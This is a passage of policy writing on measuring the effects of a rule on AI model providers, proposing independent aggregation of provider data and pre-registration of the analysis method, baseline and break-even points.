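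Providers hold much of this data and have reasons not to show it to competitors. An independent body could collect totals from each provider without seeing prompts or names. It would need figures from the providers users are likely to move to as much as from those bound by the rule, but companies outside the rule's reach have no duty to supply them. Marketplaces that sell many companies' models could supply some of the missing figures.

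Analysts should also publish their method, baseline and break-even points before the rule takes effect, much as Lang and colleagues registered their method before studying the age-check laws. Once analysts have the results, they can easily choose a buffer, control group or starting month that makes a rule look better or worse than it was.
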